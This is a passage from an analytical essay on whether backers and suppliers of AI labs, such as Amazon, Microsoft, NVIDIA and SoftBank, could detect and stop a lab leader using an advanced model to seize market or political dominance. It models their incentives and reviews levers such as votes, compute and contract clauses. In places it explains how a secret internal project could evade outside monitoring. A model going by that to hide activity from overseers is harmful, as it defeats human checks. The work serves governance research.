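The stake s appears on both sides and cancels out. A bigger stake makes the backer gain or lose more, but it doesn't change which outcome the backer prefers. Solving for q gives the highest risk of broken promises that a backer would accept:

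q < 1 − V/(pW)

For Anthropic, V is about $1.1 trillion, since Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the total and each sold for $83. Suppose dominance would multiply that value by ten, to $11 trillion, and the bid had a 20% chance of success. If the leaders were certain to honour their shareholders' claims, the expected value would be $2.2 trillion, twice what the company is worth now. If there were a 50% chance that the leaders would ignore those claims, Amazon would break even. At 75%, the expected value of Amazon's shares would fall from $161 billion to $80 billion, and Amazon should want to stop the bid.

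**Highest chance of ignored claims at which a backer still prefers the attempt**

| Value if dominant | 10% chance of success | 20% chance of success | 40% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the present value | Never prefers it | 0% | 50% |
| 10 times | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 times | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the results depend heavily on them. Assuming that failure wipes out the lab's entire value may also understate the attempt's appeal, because a lab that spent too much trying to outgrow its competitors would still have customers and models. If failure left Anthropic with half its present value, Amazon in the same example would accept up to a 70% chance that its claims would be ignored.

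On the other hand, most backers own much more than their shares in a lab. Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion at the IPO*, puts the Anthropic stake at about 5.5% of Amazon's own market value. The rest of Amazon is therefore worth about $2.7 trillion, and a dominant lab might damage it. If B is what the backer would lose elsewhere when the bid succeeds, the condition becomes

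s[p(1 − q)W − V] > pB

The size of the stake now matters, because gains on a small stake can't make up for a large loss elsewhere. If there is a 30% chance that Amazon's claims as a shareholder would be ignored, its expected gain on its Anthropic shares is $64 billion. It should still oppose the bid if success would cost the rest of its business more than $321 billion, or about 12% of Amazon's value.

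### Market dominance and political dominance

If a lab dominates only its market, the courts still work and q is close to zero. Its leaders might treat outside shareholders badly, but the shareholders could sue. The shareholders' main worry is that competition authorities might break up the company or control its prices, which would reduce W. A bid for market dominance can therefore benefit a backer greatly, unless the backer has a business that the lab would destroy.

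Political dominance makes q much larger, because the leaders can decide for themselves whether to pay. It also makes W hard to interpret, since a stake worth $10 trillion on paper is of little use to its owner if the lab's leaders control what the owner may buy.

Backers may not know which kind of bid they are helping. Suppose they think a successful lab has a 75% chance of dominating only its market, in which case the risk that their claims are ignored is 5%. They see a 25% chance that its leaders would escape the law, in which case that risk is 90%. The average risk is about 26%, well below the 50% limit in the Anthropic example, so purely financial backers would support a lab that, if it succeeded, had a one in four chance of ending the rule of law.

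A political winner may also reward its allies. *Betting on Hitler* (2008), by Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth, examined German companies whose executives or directors had links to the Nazi party. Between January and March 1933, as Hitler took power, their shares returned 5% to 8% more than those of unconnected companies. But an early supporter could later lose everything. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen had given the party money, then broke with Hitler and fled Germany in 1939. The regime confiscated his property and later imprisoned him.

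Thyssen's experience suggests that q depends on whether the leader still needs the backer after winning. A cloud company that runs the machines would keep some bargaining power as long as the leader needed its staff to run them. A fund that had provided only cash would have nothing more to offer.

### Stakes in several labs

Amazon's shares in OpenAI give it a reason to worry about an Anthropic victory. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion, which would buy 5.9%. *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), 金融界's later Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, puts the stake at about 5%. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that Deutscher reports, 5% is worth about $63 billion, and 5.9% would be worth $74 billion. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is therefore worth roughly two and a half times its stake in OpenAI.

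Suppose a successful bid by one lab makes the other lab worthless, while a failed bid leaves it unharmed. The loss B is then the backer's stake in the other lab. The table keeps the 20% chance of success and the tenfold gain. Microsoft's stakes are Siegler's March estimates at November prices, so they are rougher than Amazon's.

**How stakes in both labs change a backer's preference**

| Backer | Lab making the bid | Stake in that lab | Stake in the other | Highest acceptable chance of ignored claims |
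|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | $161bn | $63bn | 46% |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $63bn | $161bn | 24% |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $288bn | $14bn | just under 50% |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $14bn | $288bn | opposes it even at 0% |

Cross-holding therefore gives a backer a much stronger reason to restrain the lab in which it owns less. But a backer usually has the most leverage over the lab it has financed and supplied most heavily. Microsoft, for example, has little reason to restrain OpenAI to protect its small stake in Anthropic.

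A failed bid might also help the other lab. If OpenAI ruined itself and its customers moved to Anthropic, raising Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would accept up to about a 34% chance that OpenAI would ignore Amazon's claims, instead of 24%.

Siegler regards these investments as hedges on the technology companies' own AI work. A hedge makes its owner care less about which company wins, without making it care whether any company does. Amazon, for example, would do well if Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the market together.

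Cross-holding can create other conflicts. In a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warns investors that cloud providers may give priority to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships as FTC chair, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

### Evidence from airlines

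Economists have studied a related problem, in which the same investment funds own shares in several competitors. An airline that starts a price war may win passengers, but an investor who also owns shares in its rivals loses on those shares what it gains on the airline's. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, 2018) examined American air routes between 2001 and 2014 and found that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

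Investors may buy airline shares because they expect fares to rise, so a correlation between common ownership and fares does not by itself show that common ownership raises fares. Azar and his colleagues therefore also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The purchase combined the two firms' airline shares for reasons that had little to do with air fares. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase increased common ownership most.

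Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone rejected the earlier study's conclusion in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found that the correlation with fares came from one part of the study's measure, the airlines' market shares on each route, and not from the other, the overlap among their owners. The results also changed with the assumptions about who controlled airlines during bankruptcy. Scott Hemphill and Marcel Kahan raised a different objection in *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership* (2020). They found little evidence for most of the ways funds could supposedly persuade managers to compete less.

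The objection about persuasion is weaker for AI companies because a cloud company can decide which lab gets scarce chips first, while an airline's shareholders had to influence managers through votes or conversations. If Azar and his colleagues are right about investors' motives, Amazon would prefer that the two labs it backs compete less fiercely. Weaker competition might slow a race between them, but it would also help them charge more. Neither effect would stop the head of one lab from using its models to escape the law.

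### Cloud companies and NVIDIA

A cloud company earns more in rent, resale fees and investment gains as the lab it backs grows. But a lab with no competitors left might no longer need cloud companies to find customers, and could demand lower fees and rent.

The investment gains are already large enough to affect the cloud companies' reported profits. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's private holdings added $62.9 billion to its profits between January and September 2026, most of it from Anthropic. Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake. An Amazon executive who publicly accused Anthropic's leaders of wrongdoing would risk reversing part of Amazon's gain in the next quarterly report, while any benefit to the public would not appear in the company's accounts.

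Google has the most to lose from an Anthropic victory because it sells its own Gemini models to many of the same businesses. Its Anthropic shares were worth about $147 billion at the offering price. Under the earlier assumptions, and with no risk that investors' claims would be ignored, Google would expect to gain another $147 billion from the bid. It should still oppose the bid if an Anthropic victory would cost the rest of Alphabet more than $735 billion. A loss that large is plausible if people begin to use Claude instead of Google's search engine.

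Amazon's conduct towards OpenAI suggests that it values cloud orders highly. According to 金融界's summary, OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor made the required technical breakthrough when Amazon paid the last of its $50 billion in July. Amazon could have withheld $35 billion, and it agreed to pay only once it had secured the business it wanted. By then OpenAI had renegotiated a contract with Microsoft that had prevented Amazon from supplying OpenAI freely.

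NVIDIA sells chips, so it does best when many rich customers compete for them. A single dominant lab could bargain for lower prices, or design its own chips and stop buying NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's roughly 4% stake in OpenAI is worth about $50 billion. Assuming the same probabilities and no risk that OpenAI would ignore its shareholders' claims, NVIDIA should oppose an OpenAI bid if success would reduce the value of its chip business by more than $250 billion. That is about 5% of what NVIDIA was worth in late 2025, roughly $5 trillion.

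But NVIDIA profits from the race even if it would dislike having a winner. Labs that fear falling behind buy more chips, and NVIDIA helps them pay. Dina reports that, apart from its lease guarantee for OpenAI, NVIDIA might help arrange as much as $350 billion to finance OpenAI's chip purchases. It also owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX. NVIDIA therefore has good reason to keep several labs in business, which would make it harder for any one of them to dominate the market, but much less reason to slow any of them down.

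### SoftBank's dependence on OpenAI

SoftBank's fortunes depend more on OpenAI than any large technology company's do. Singh reports in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral* that at the end of September SoftBank valued its OpenAI shares, for which it had paid $54.6 billion, at $99.6 billion. It then invested another $10 billion. At the November valuation, its 13% stake would be worth about $162 billion.

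SoftBank has also borrowed $10 billion in what it calls a "loan using OpenAI shares". The lenders' security is the borrower's cash account, not the shares, but if OpenAI's shares fall far enough, SoftBank must add cash or repay the loan early. SoftBank is also backing data centres in Texas and Ohio where OpenAI is due to become its tenant. The Ohio lease would run for 20 years.

These ties would make SoftBank reluctant to challenge OpenAI's leaders in public. If a scandal halved OpenAI's value, SoftBank would lose about $81 billion on paper and might need up to $10 billion in cash at short notice. A long pause for safety could have the same effect even if it made OpenAI a better investment in the end.

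Debt can also make an investor more willing to gamble. Suppose an investor has borrowed $100 billion against shares worth $160 billion and has no other assets, so its own stake is $60 billion. The lab makes a bid for dominance that has a 10% chance of success. Success would multiply the value of the shares tenfold, but there is a 50% chance that the lab's leaders would then ignore outsiders' claims. The bid halves the shares' expected value to $80 billion. But the investor now has a 5% chance of ending up with $1.5 trillion after repaying its debt, which is worth $75 billion on average, or $15 billion more than its original stake. In every other case, it loses its $60 billion and the lenders bear the rest of the loss.

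This only partly describes SoftBank, because the loan is small compared with its OpenAI stake and it has other valuable assets to protect, including most of the chip designer Arm. The effect would be stronger if SoftBank borrowed much more to build data centres for OpenAI.

### Venture firms

Most venture funds aim to return their investors' money within about ten years. Their managers usually receive around 20% of the profit but don't repay losses. Suppose a fund paid $100 million for shares now worth $500 million. If it sells today, its managers earn $80 million. A gamble with a one in ten chance of multiplying the shares' value by ten, and a nine in ten chance of making them worthless, has the same expected value as selling, but the managers' expected reward is $98 million.

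Venture firms become more cautious as a fund nears its deadline, when managers need to sell their holdings more than they need to take another risk. A stock market listing lets them do so. They can sell their Anthropic shares as the price rises, before anyone knows whether the company will become dominant or what its leaders would do if it did. They can therefore profit from the early stages of a bid for dominance even if its success would make the shares worthless.

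Some venture firms also spend money to influence AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI, helped launch the political fund Leading the Future in August 2025. The fund began with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other supporters. It opposes candidates who favour strict state rules on AI, which it says would slow American companies and help China.

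Investors who oppose regulation can weaken the outside checks that protect their own shares. If no authority is allowed to inspect an unreleased model, investors are also less likely to learn that a lab's leader has trained it to serve one person. Opposing regulation is an ordinary business aim, however, and is not evidence that investors want a leader to escape the courts.

### State funds

Government-owned investors want more than a financial return. MGX, an investment company controlled by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, invested in xAI in early 2026. The Gulf states hope AI will replace some of their income from oil and gas, and they can offer land, cheap energy and quick building permits. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data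 centre in Abu Dhabi, within a planned five-gigawatt campus.

Singapore's GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. GIC manages part of the country's reserves and aims for steady returns over decades. Singapore is a small trading state that depends heavily on foreign courts and international rules, so it would have much to lose if a lab's leader no longer had to obey them.

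In a July 2025 message to Anthropic's employees that WIRED obtained, Dario Amodei discussed the danger of taking Gulf money. Anthropic had turned down Saudi investment the year before on national security grounds, although a UAE investment firm bought part of the Anthropic stake that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling. Amodei wrote in the message that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*).

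Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted investments from authoritarian regimes to be "purely financial", giving the investors no leverage. But he conceded that they could gain "some soft power", because Anthropic would hope for their money in later rounds. He also feared that the largest sums might come with other demands. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his conclusion that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

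Amodei's account is valuable because he leads a lab and explains how an investor without formal rights could still influence him. It also shows how competition weakened his resistance. He described a race to the bottom in which companies gained by getting closer to Gulf governments, and said Anthropic would be at a serious disadvantage if it held out alone. Since its public offering, Anthropic has much less need for new money from any one fund.

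Data centres give a host government more lasting influence than shares do, because it can cut their power or send in the police regardless of the contract. A government might use this influence to stop a lab's leader, since a private company that dominated politics would threaten its authority. It might instead protect the leader from American courts in return for access to the strongest model. The United States can limit this danger by deciding which advanced chips companies may export to the region.

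A government's choice therefore doesn't fit the share-price model well, because a government could accept a large financial loss to keep its independence or gain a military advantage. It is also potentially the most effective opponent of a bid for political dominance, or the most useful ally.

### Does the profit motive defeat safety rules?

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita drew lessons from Sam Altman's dismissal and return. He believes that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. He doubts that any company has yet managed to do so when enough money is at stake, according to Board Agenda (2023).

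Tallarita gives two reasons, according to a Jotwell review of his article. First, investors can get around the rules. Microsoft, for example, could have hired Altman and his team, in effect buying OpenAI without paying the other shareholders. Second, a lab with airtight limits on profit would lose investors to one with vague limits, which could then buy more chips and move ahead.

He takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use it for the gradual loss of a company's social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to run the company less ethically. Suppose a shareholder would pay $1,000 to prevent the resulting harm but has only a one in 10,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. Refusing the offer is worth 10 cents to that shareholder, who will sell for an extra dollar. If most shareholders reason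 this way, the unethical bidder wins. Directors who fear such a bid may cut the company's social commitments first.

This process can't happen at Anthropic while its founders control 50.1% of the general vote. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that weakening shareholders was not enough, because employees and large suppliers, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", also own shares. They want the share price to rise, and the lab can't work without them. At OpenAI in 2023, they brought Altman back even though the directors were legally free to refuse.

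OpenAI's former cap on investor profits shows why drift could matter for dominance. The chapter puts the cap at up to 100 times an investor's money, so someone who had invested $1 billion could receive at most $100 billion. In the model, such a cap reduces W for the backer and makes an extreme gamble less attractive. OpenAI removed it in the 2025 restructuring. Altman said the cap had made sense when one dominant AGI project seemed likely, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. If one lab does become dominant, the cap meant for that case will be gone.

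Anthropic's public offering provides mixed evidence of drift. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, so that it sounds like a normal company. About five weeks later, Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks. This suggests that it was more willing to make such sacrifices than the filing implied, though six weeks was a fairly small sacrifice.

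### Losses that might make investors cautious

Fried and Reiter (2026) have more confidence in investors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they warn that directors chosen to protect a mission can do too much, and they give two examples. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. The fight cost Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, billions in market value. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter see a similar failure at OpenAI, where the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 nearly wiped out the investors and may have made the company less safe.

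OpenAI's case only weakly supports their view that investors should be able to remove such directors, because nobody knows whether the company would have been safer if the dismissal had stood.

Investors can also lose money when a lab behaves badly. Prosecutors can fine it, customers can leave, and governments can cancel contracts or restrict its products. Cloud companies are especially exposed because they need regulators' goodwill for their many other businesses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) notes that the FTC was already examining large technology companies' AI deals when OpenAI raised the $15 billion. A backer that appeared to have helped a lab's leader break the law would invite much closer scrutiny.

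Restraint can be profitable. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, Claude became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores, and the company reported a record number of sign-ups in a day, according to Fortune (2026). Tallarita thinks the best hope for private AI governance is to make safety profitable in this way. But customers could reward Anthropic only because the dispute was public. They can't reward an executive for refusing to build a secret weapon, or a backer for quietly stopping one, if they never learn about it.

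The threat of legal and reputational losses works best against misconduct that outsiders can see while courts and regulators still function. It gives backers a reason to oppose a clumsy bid for political dominance, which would probably end in prosecution and a worthless company. The threat is weaker if backers expect the bid to succeed, because a backer that depended on the winner's goodwill would gain more from staying on friendly terms than from reporting what it knew.

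## Whether the levers would work in time

Suppose a lab has finished a model far stronger than any competitor's. Its chief executive postpones the release, and a small group of loyal colleagues starts using the model to gain power over rivals and officials. To stop this, a large backer that stands to lose from it would have to find out what is happening, have a legal right to act, persuade enough other backers to join in, and accept its own losses, all while the lab still needs what the backer provides.

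The backer has to succeed at every step, so the least likely step, which is probably finding out, matters most. In an invented example, a backer with a 20% chance of finding out and a 90% chance of managing each of the other four steps would succeed 13% of the time (0.2 × 0.9⁴). Making the other four certain would raise that only to 20%, while doubling the chance of finding out would raise it to 26%.

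### What backers can see

Investors in private companies usually negotiate for information. The National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, publishes model contracts that many startups adapt, and NVCA (2024) lists information rights among the most common terms of an investors' rights agreement. These rights typically cover financial statements, budgets and visits to the company's offices. The company can usually withhold trade secrets and exclude competitors, and the rights normally end when it goes public. Rijo reports that Anthropic's October filing includes an investors' rights agreement. Even under generous terms, an investor would learn how much Anthropic spent on computing but not what a model was doing.

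Foreign investors have an extra reason to avoid inside information. NVCA (2025) lists rights that can expose a foreign investment to US national security review, including access to important unpublished technical information and a board seat or observer role. To avoid such a review, a state fund has to give up the information most likely to reveal a bid for dominance.

As shareholders, Amazon and Google can still inspect a company's records under Delaware law if they have a proper purpose. A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing must show a credible basis for the suspicion, and since a 2025 amendment it mostly gets formal documents such as board minutes. If the chief executive has kept the project from the board, it won't appear in the minutes. Financial auditors are unlikely to find it either, because they check whether a lab owed a $2 billion computing bill, not whether the research behind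 the bill was legitimate.

Cloud partners see more. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a provider could probably tell from billing records and basic technical data about its machines whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the work takes. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider can't verify what the customer trains on or which safety tests it runs.

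An unreleased model running inside a lab would therefore look much like a released one answering customers. Heavy computing use that brought in no revenue might seem odd, but labs also spend a great deal on ordinary research, and each supplier sees only its own part of the total. Microsoft's licence may give it a right to OpenAI's internal models, but Microsoft can ask only for models it knows about.

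Government sees a little of what happens inside the labs. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to send state officials summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The developers write these summaries themselves, and backers don't receive them. A backer's best source is probably a lab employee who is willing to talk.

### A right to act, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5

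A backer that has evidence can rarely use its votes or contracts to act on it while the lab pays its bills and meets its targets. The backer can still go to the authorities, as Amazon did in June 2026.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers found a way around them, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The commerce secretary then barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5, without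 permission. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline.

Five other companies had warned officials, and Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

The shutdown came a day after Jassy's call, faster than almost anything a backer could achieve through votes or funding. But Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, which is why Amazon could test it. The administration had also been quarrelling with Anthropic for months, and the National Security Agency was already pushing for export controls. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to go so far, so the episode is weak evidence that Amazon meant to restrain Anthropic.

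The order would also have done little against a secret project. It restricted who could use the models, but not what Anthropic could do with them. It covered the company's foreign employees, but a few American employees could have kept using both models internally.

### One supplier's withdrawal is another's sale

A lab with several suppliers can survive the loss of one, so a supplier that wants to stop the lab's leader usually needs others to join it. Suppose a lab has three suppliers, at least two must withdraw to stop its leader, and the leader's success would cost each supplier $40 billion. A supplier that withdraws loses $5 billion in rent, while one that stays keeps that rent and could win $3 billion of business from those that leave, so withdrawing is $8 billion worse than staying. A supplier should therefore withdraw only if there is more than a 20% chance (8 ÷ 40) that its own decision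 will determine whether the leader is stopped.

That threshold is fairly low. But if the supplier thinks the accusation has only a 25% chance of being true, its expected loss from the bid falls to $10 billion and the threshold rises to 80%. Good evidence would do more to bring suppliers together than compensating them for part of the lost rent would.

Disapproval has not kept suppliers away from a lab for long. Axios noted that Elon Musk was selling Anthropic computing power within three months of calling it "evil". When Microsoft refused OpenAI extra capacity in 2017, Google supplied it.

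Suppliers also know little about each other's dealings with a lab. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion. A supplier deciding whether to withdraw might not know how much capacity the others could offer to replace its own.

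Competition law makes it risky for suppliers to discuss and agree on a boycott, but a government can remove that risk. Under section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, companies can cooperate through a government-sponsored agreement that gives them a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to set up an agreement that let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The agreement took effect only in August, months after the emergency began.

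### When the supplier depends on the lab

Even suppliers that agree on the danger may be unable to afford to break with an AI company. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. The gap came from different ways of counting sales through cloud partners, not from lost customers. CoreWeave's shares still fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6%, Broadcom's 5% and NVIDIA's 3%. Cape Fear Advisors cautions that the timing doesn't prove that the report caused the falls.

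If NVIDIA was still worth about $5 trillion, as it was in late 2025, a 3% fall in its share price cost its shareholders $150 billion, about three times the value of its stake in OpenAI. Publicly accusing OpenAI's chief executive of trying to escape the law would presumably do much more damage than a dispute about accounting.

Small suppliers are even more exposed. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that commitments from the labs equal 3,133 times annual revenue at the data-centre company Nscale and 2,057 times at SB Energy. Neither could easily replace such a customer. Broadcom is far larger, but it also has reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic, because it is Anthropic's supplier, lender and now shareholder. It bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, according to Zinner.

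Suppliers that depend on a lab have a reason to want a reckless leader replaced, because they need the lab to survive for years. But they don't have the votes to replace the leader, and shutting down the lab would end the business they depend on.

### Whether the lab would still need its backers

AI progress weakens employees' leverage over a lab's leaders more than it weakens the other checks on them. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that soldiers and civil servants limit what an American president can do, because their values and interests often differ from the president's. Replacing them with AI systems could weaken that limit. Researchers limit a lab's chief executive in the same way, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when nearly all of them threatened to leave. If AI systems did 90% of a lab's work, a mass resignation might reduce its output by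 only a tenth. There would also be fewer people to notice a secret project and report it.

The need for machines lasts longer. No model can run without chips, electricity and buildings, and even excellent software can't build a power station in a month. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth it has already ordered. The technicians who run rented data centres work for the cloud company, so the lab's leaders can't dismiss them. A technical lead over rivals may even increase a supplier's leverage. If a better model raises the profit from each gigawatt from $10 billion to $50 billion, losing a gigawatt costs the lab five times as much.

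A lab can turn customers away to keep a secret project running. If the project uses one of the lab's 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, suppliers would have to remove more than 5 to slow it down. If better methods then halved the computing it needed every six months, a quarter of a gigawatt would be enough after a year. The lab could also offer other suppliers several times the usual rent.

The lead might also become decisive before anyone settles the contract dispute. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI systems were already helping to build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. If two or three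 months matter that much, SpaceX's 90 days' notice could give a lab's leader time for another round of improvement. Courts are slower still; Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI took 21 months to reach a verdict.

Suppose a leader needs nine months to get beyond the reach of the law. A supplier learns of the plan after four months, investigates for one month and then gives 90 days' notice. The supplier shuts off the machines after eight months, one month before the plan would have succeeded. If the supplier hesitates for another two months, or the lab finds replacement machines during the notice period, the plan succeeds.

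A company's need for chips would probably last longer than any lead it gained over its rivals, but that need protects its backers only while someone enforces their ownership of the machines. A leader who controlled the police or the army could keep a data centre running against its owner's wishes. Backers therefore have the most leverage early in a bid for power, when they have little evidence that one is under way.

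**The five steps for each lever at OpenAI and Anthropic**

| Step | Votes | Compute | Funding | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Directors may know; the largest outside investors have no seat | Suppliers see the amount and type of work, not its purpose | Investors see accounts and missed targets | Microsoft sees the models it receives |
| Right to act | Outside investors can't replace the directors | Refusing orders is free; stopping service usually takes a breach, but SpaceX will need only notice | Only if the lab misses a condition | Microsoft can use its copy but can't stop OpenAI |
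| Agreement | Even all outside investors together would lose | Most large suppliers must join | Other investors and lenders must also refuse | Microsoft can act alone |
| Backer's own loss | Small, unless the share price falls | Rent, future orders and share value | A smaller stake, or damages for wrongful refusal | The cost of running the model |
| Effect in time | None while the present voting rules last | Hours after a suspension; months after notice or refused orders | Months or years, and little while the lab has cash | Only if OpenAI hands over its strongest model early |

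Of these levers, only withholding compute could physically stop a project. Microsoft can use its licence without coordinating with others, but this would reduce OpenAI's advantage without ending the project.

### Companies that supply their own machines

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI mostly use their owners' money and data centres, so outside backers have little to withhold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employs DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and can dismiss him, cut his budget or inspect the work on its machines. It therefore has nearly all the powers over DeepMind that Amazon lacks over Anthropic. But no outsider has those powers over Alphabet, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes.

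Zuckerberg and Musk have similar control of their companies. Meta has begun to use outside finance for data centres. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took an 80% stake in a $27 billion venture to build one in Louisiana. A financier like Blue Owl could refuse to pay for the next site, though Meta's advertising profits would cover much of the cost.

SpaceX is unusual because some of its rivals are also its customers. Anthropic may soon provide nearly half of its revenue, and Google rents chips from it too, so either could hurt Musk by leaving. Google also held $94.1 billion of SpaceX stock in July 2026, according to a briefing published with The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. By then SpaceX's shares had fallen from an offering price of $135 to $118.24, but this didn't change how many votes Musk held.

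All three companies still need chips from TSMC and power from the grid. If TSMC refused to supply them, they could add fewer machines, but the ones they own would keep running. Measures that work only through backers would therefore restrain OpenAI and Anthropic but not some of their richest competitors. They would also give both labs another reason to build their own data centres.

### Safety conditions in contracts

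Backers could start by writing safety conditions into their contracts, since none of the known funding conditions concerns safety. Musk's claimed right to take back SpaceX's computers is a poor template, because he would presumably decide for himself whether Anthropic's AI had harmed humanity.

A more useful clause would name an independent judge and an event that the judge could verify, such as a lab's refusal to let inspectors examine an unreleased model. If the judge confirmed the event, the supplier would have to stop adding capacity, without owing damages, while existing customers kept their service. Because the contract would already establish the supplier's right to act, the supplier would face less legal risk, but it would still lose future orders. A project that needed no extra machines could still continue.

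A lab would prefer a supplier that didn't ask for such a clause. Banks faced a similar problem when they financed dams, mines and pipelines. In 2003 ten of them adopted the Equator Principles, a common set of environmental and social standards for large projects, and more than 100 financial institutions have since joined. Borrowers promise in their loan contracts to meet the standards, and independent experts monitor the riskiest projects. A borrower gains less by switching banks if most of them ask for the same promise. Cloud companies could copy this approach, though there are so few of them that one refusal would leave a large share of the market without the clause.

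### Cloud companies as reporters and enforcers

Heim and colleagues propose giving cloud companies legal duties, so that their cooperation would no longer depend on bargaining. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers' computing, verify who those customers were and what kind of work they ran, and restrict access for those that broke the rules. Banks have comparable duties to prevent money laundering. A regulator that received records from every provider could calculate a lab's total computing use, which no single provider can do.

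The proposal also covers computing that a company provides to itself, so Google, Meta and SpaceX could not avoid it by owning their machines. It would work less well for such companies, because they would be reporting on their own conduct. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers may try to disguise their work and that labs could move to countries with weaker rules.

The United States took a first step in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The duties did not cover American labs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Fable 5 order used export law instead. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the Fable 5 order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed those powers for publicly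 available AI services.

Federal AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders have called for a bill, but the White House may oppose it.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's, would help most with the step at which backers are weakest, because they could see how the lab uses a model before release. Anthropic promised such evaluators permanent access in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*) and has since begun working with them.

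This goes further than Anthropic's earlier proposal. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for independent evaluators to publish reviews of developers' own tests and risk reports. In September, Amodei admitted that however long such reports were, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball quotes him. His November essay proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits. The law would also pace development at the frontier and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

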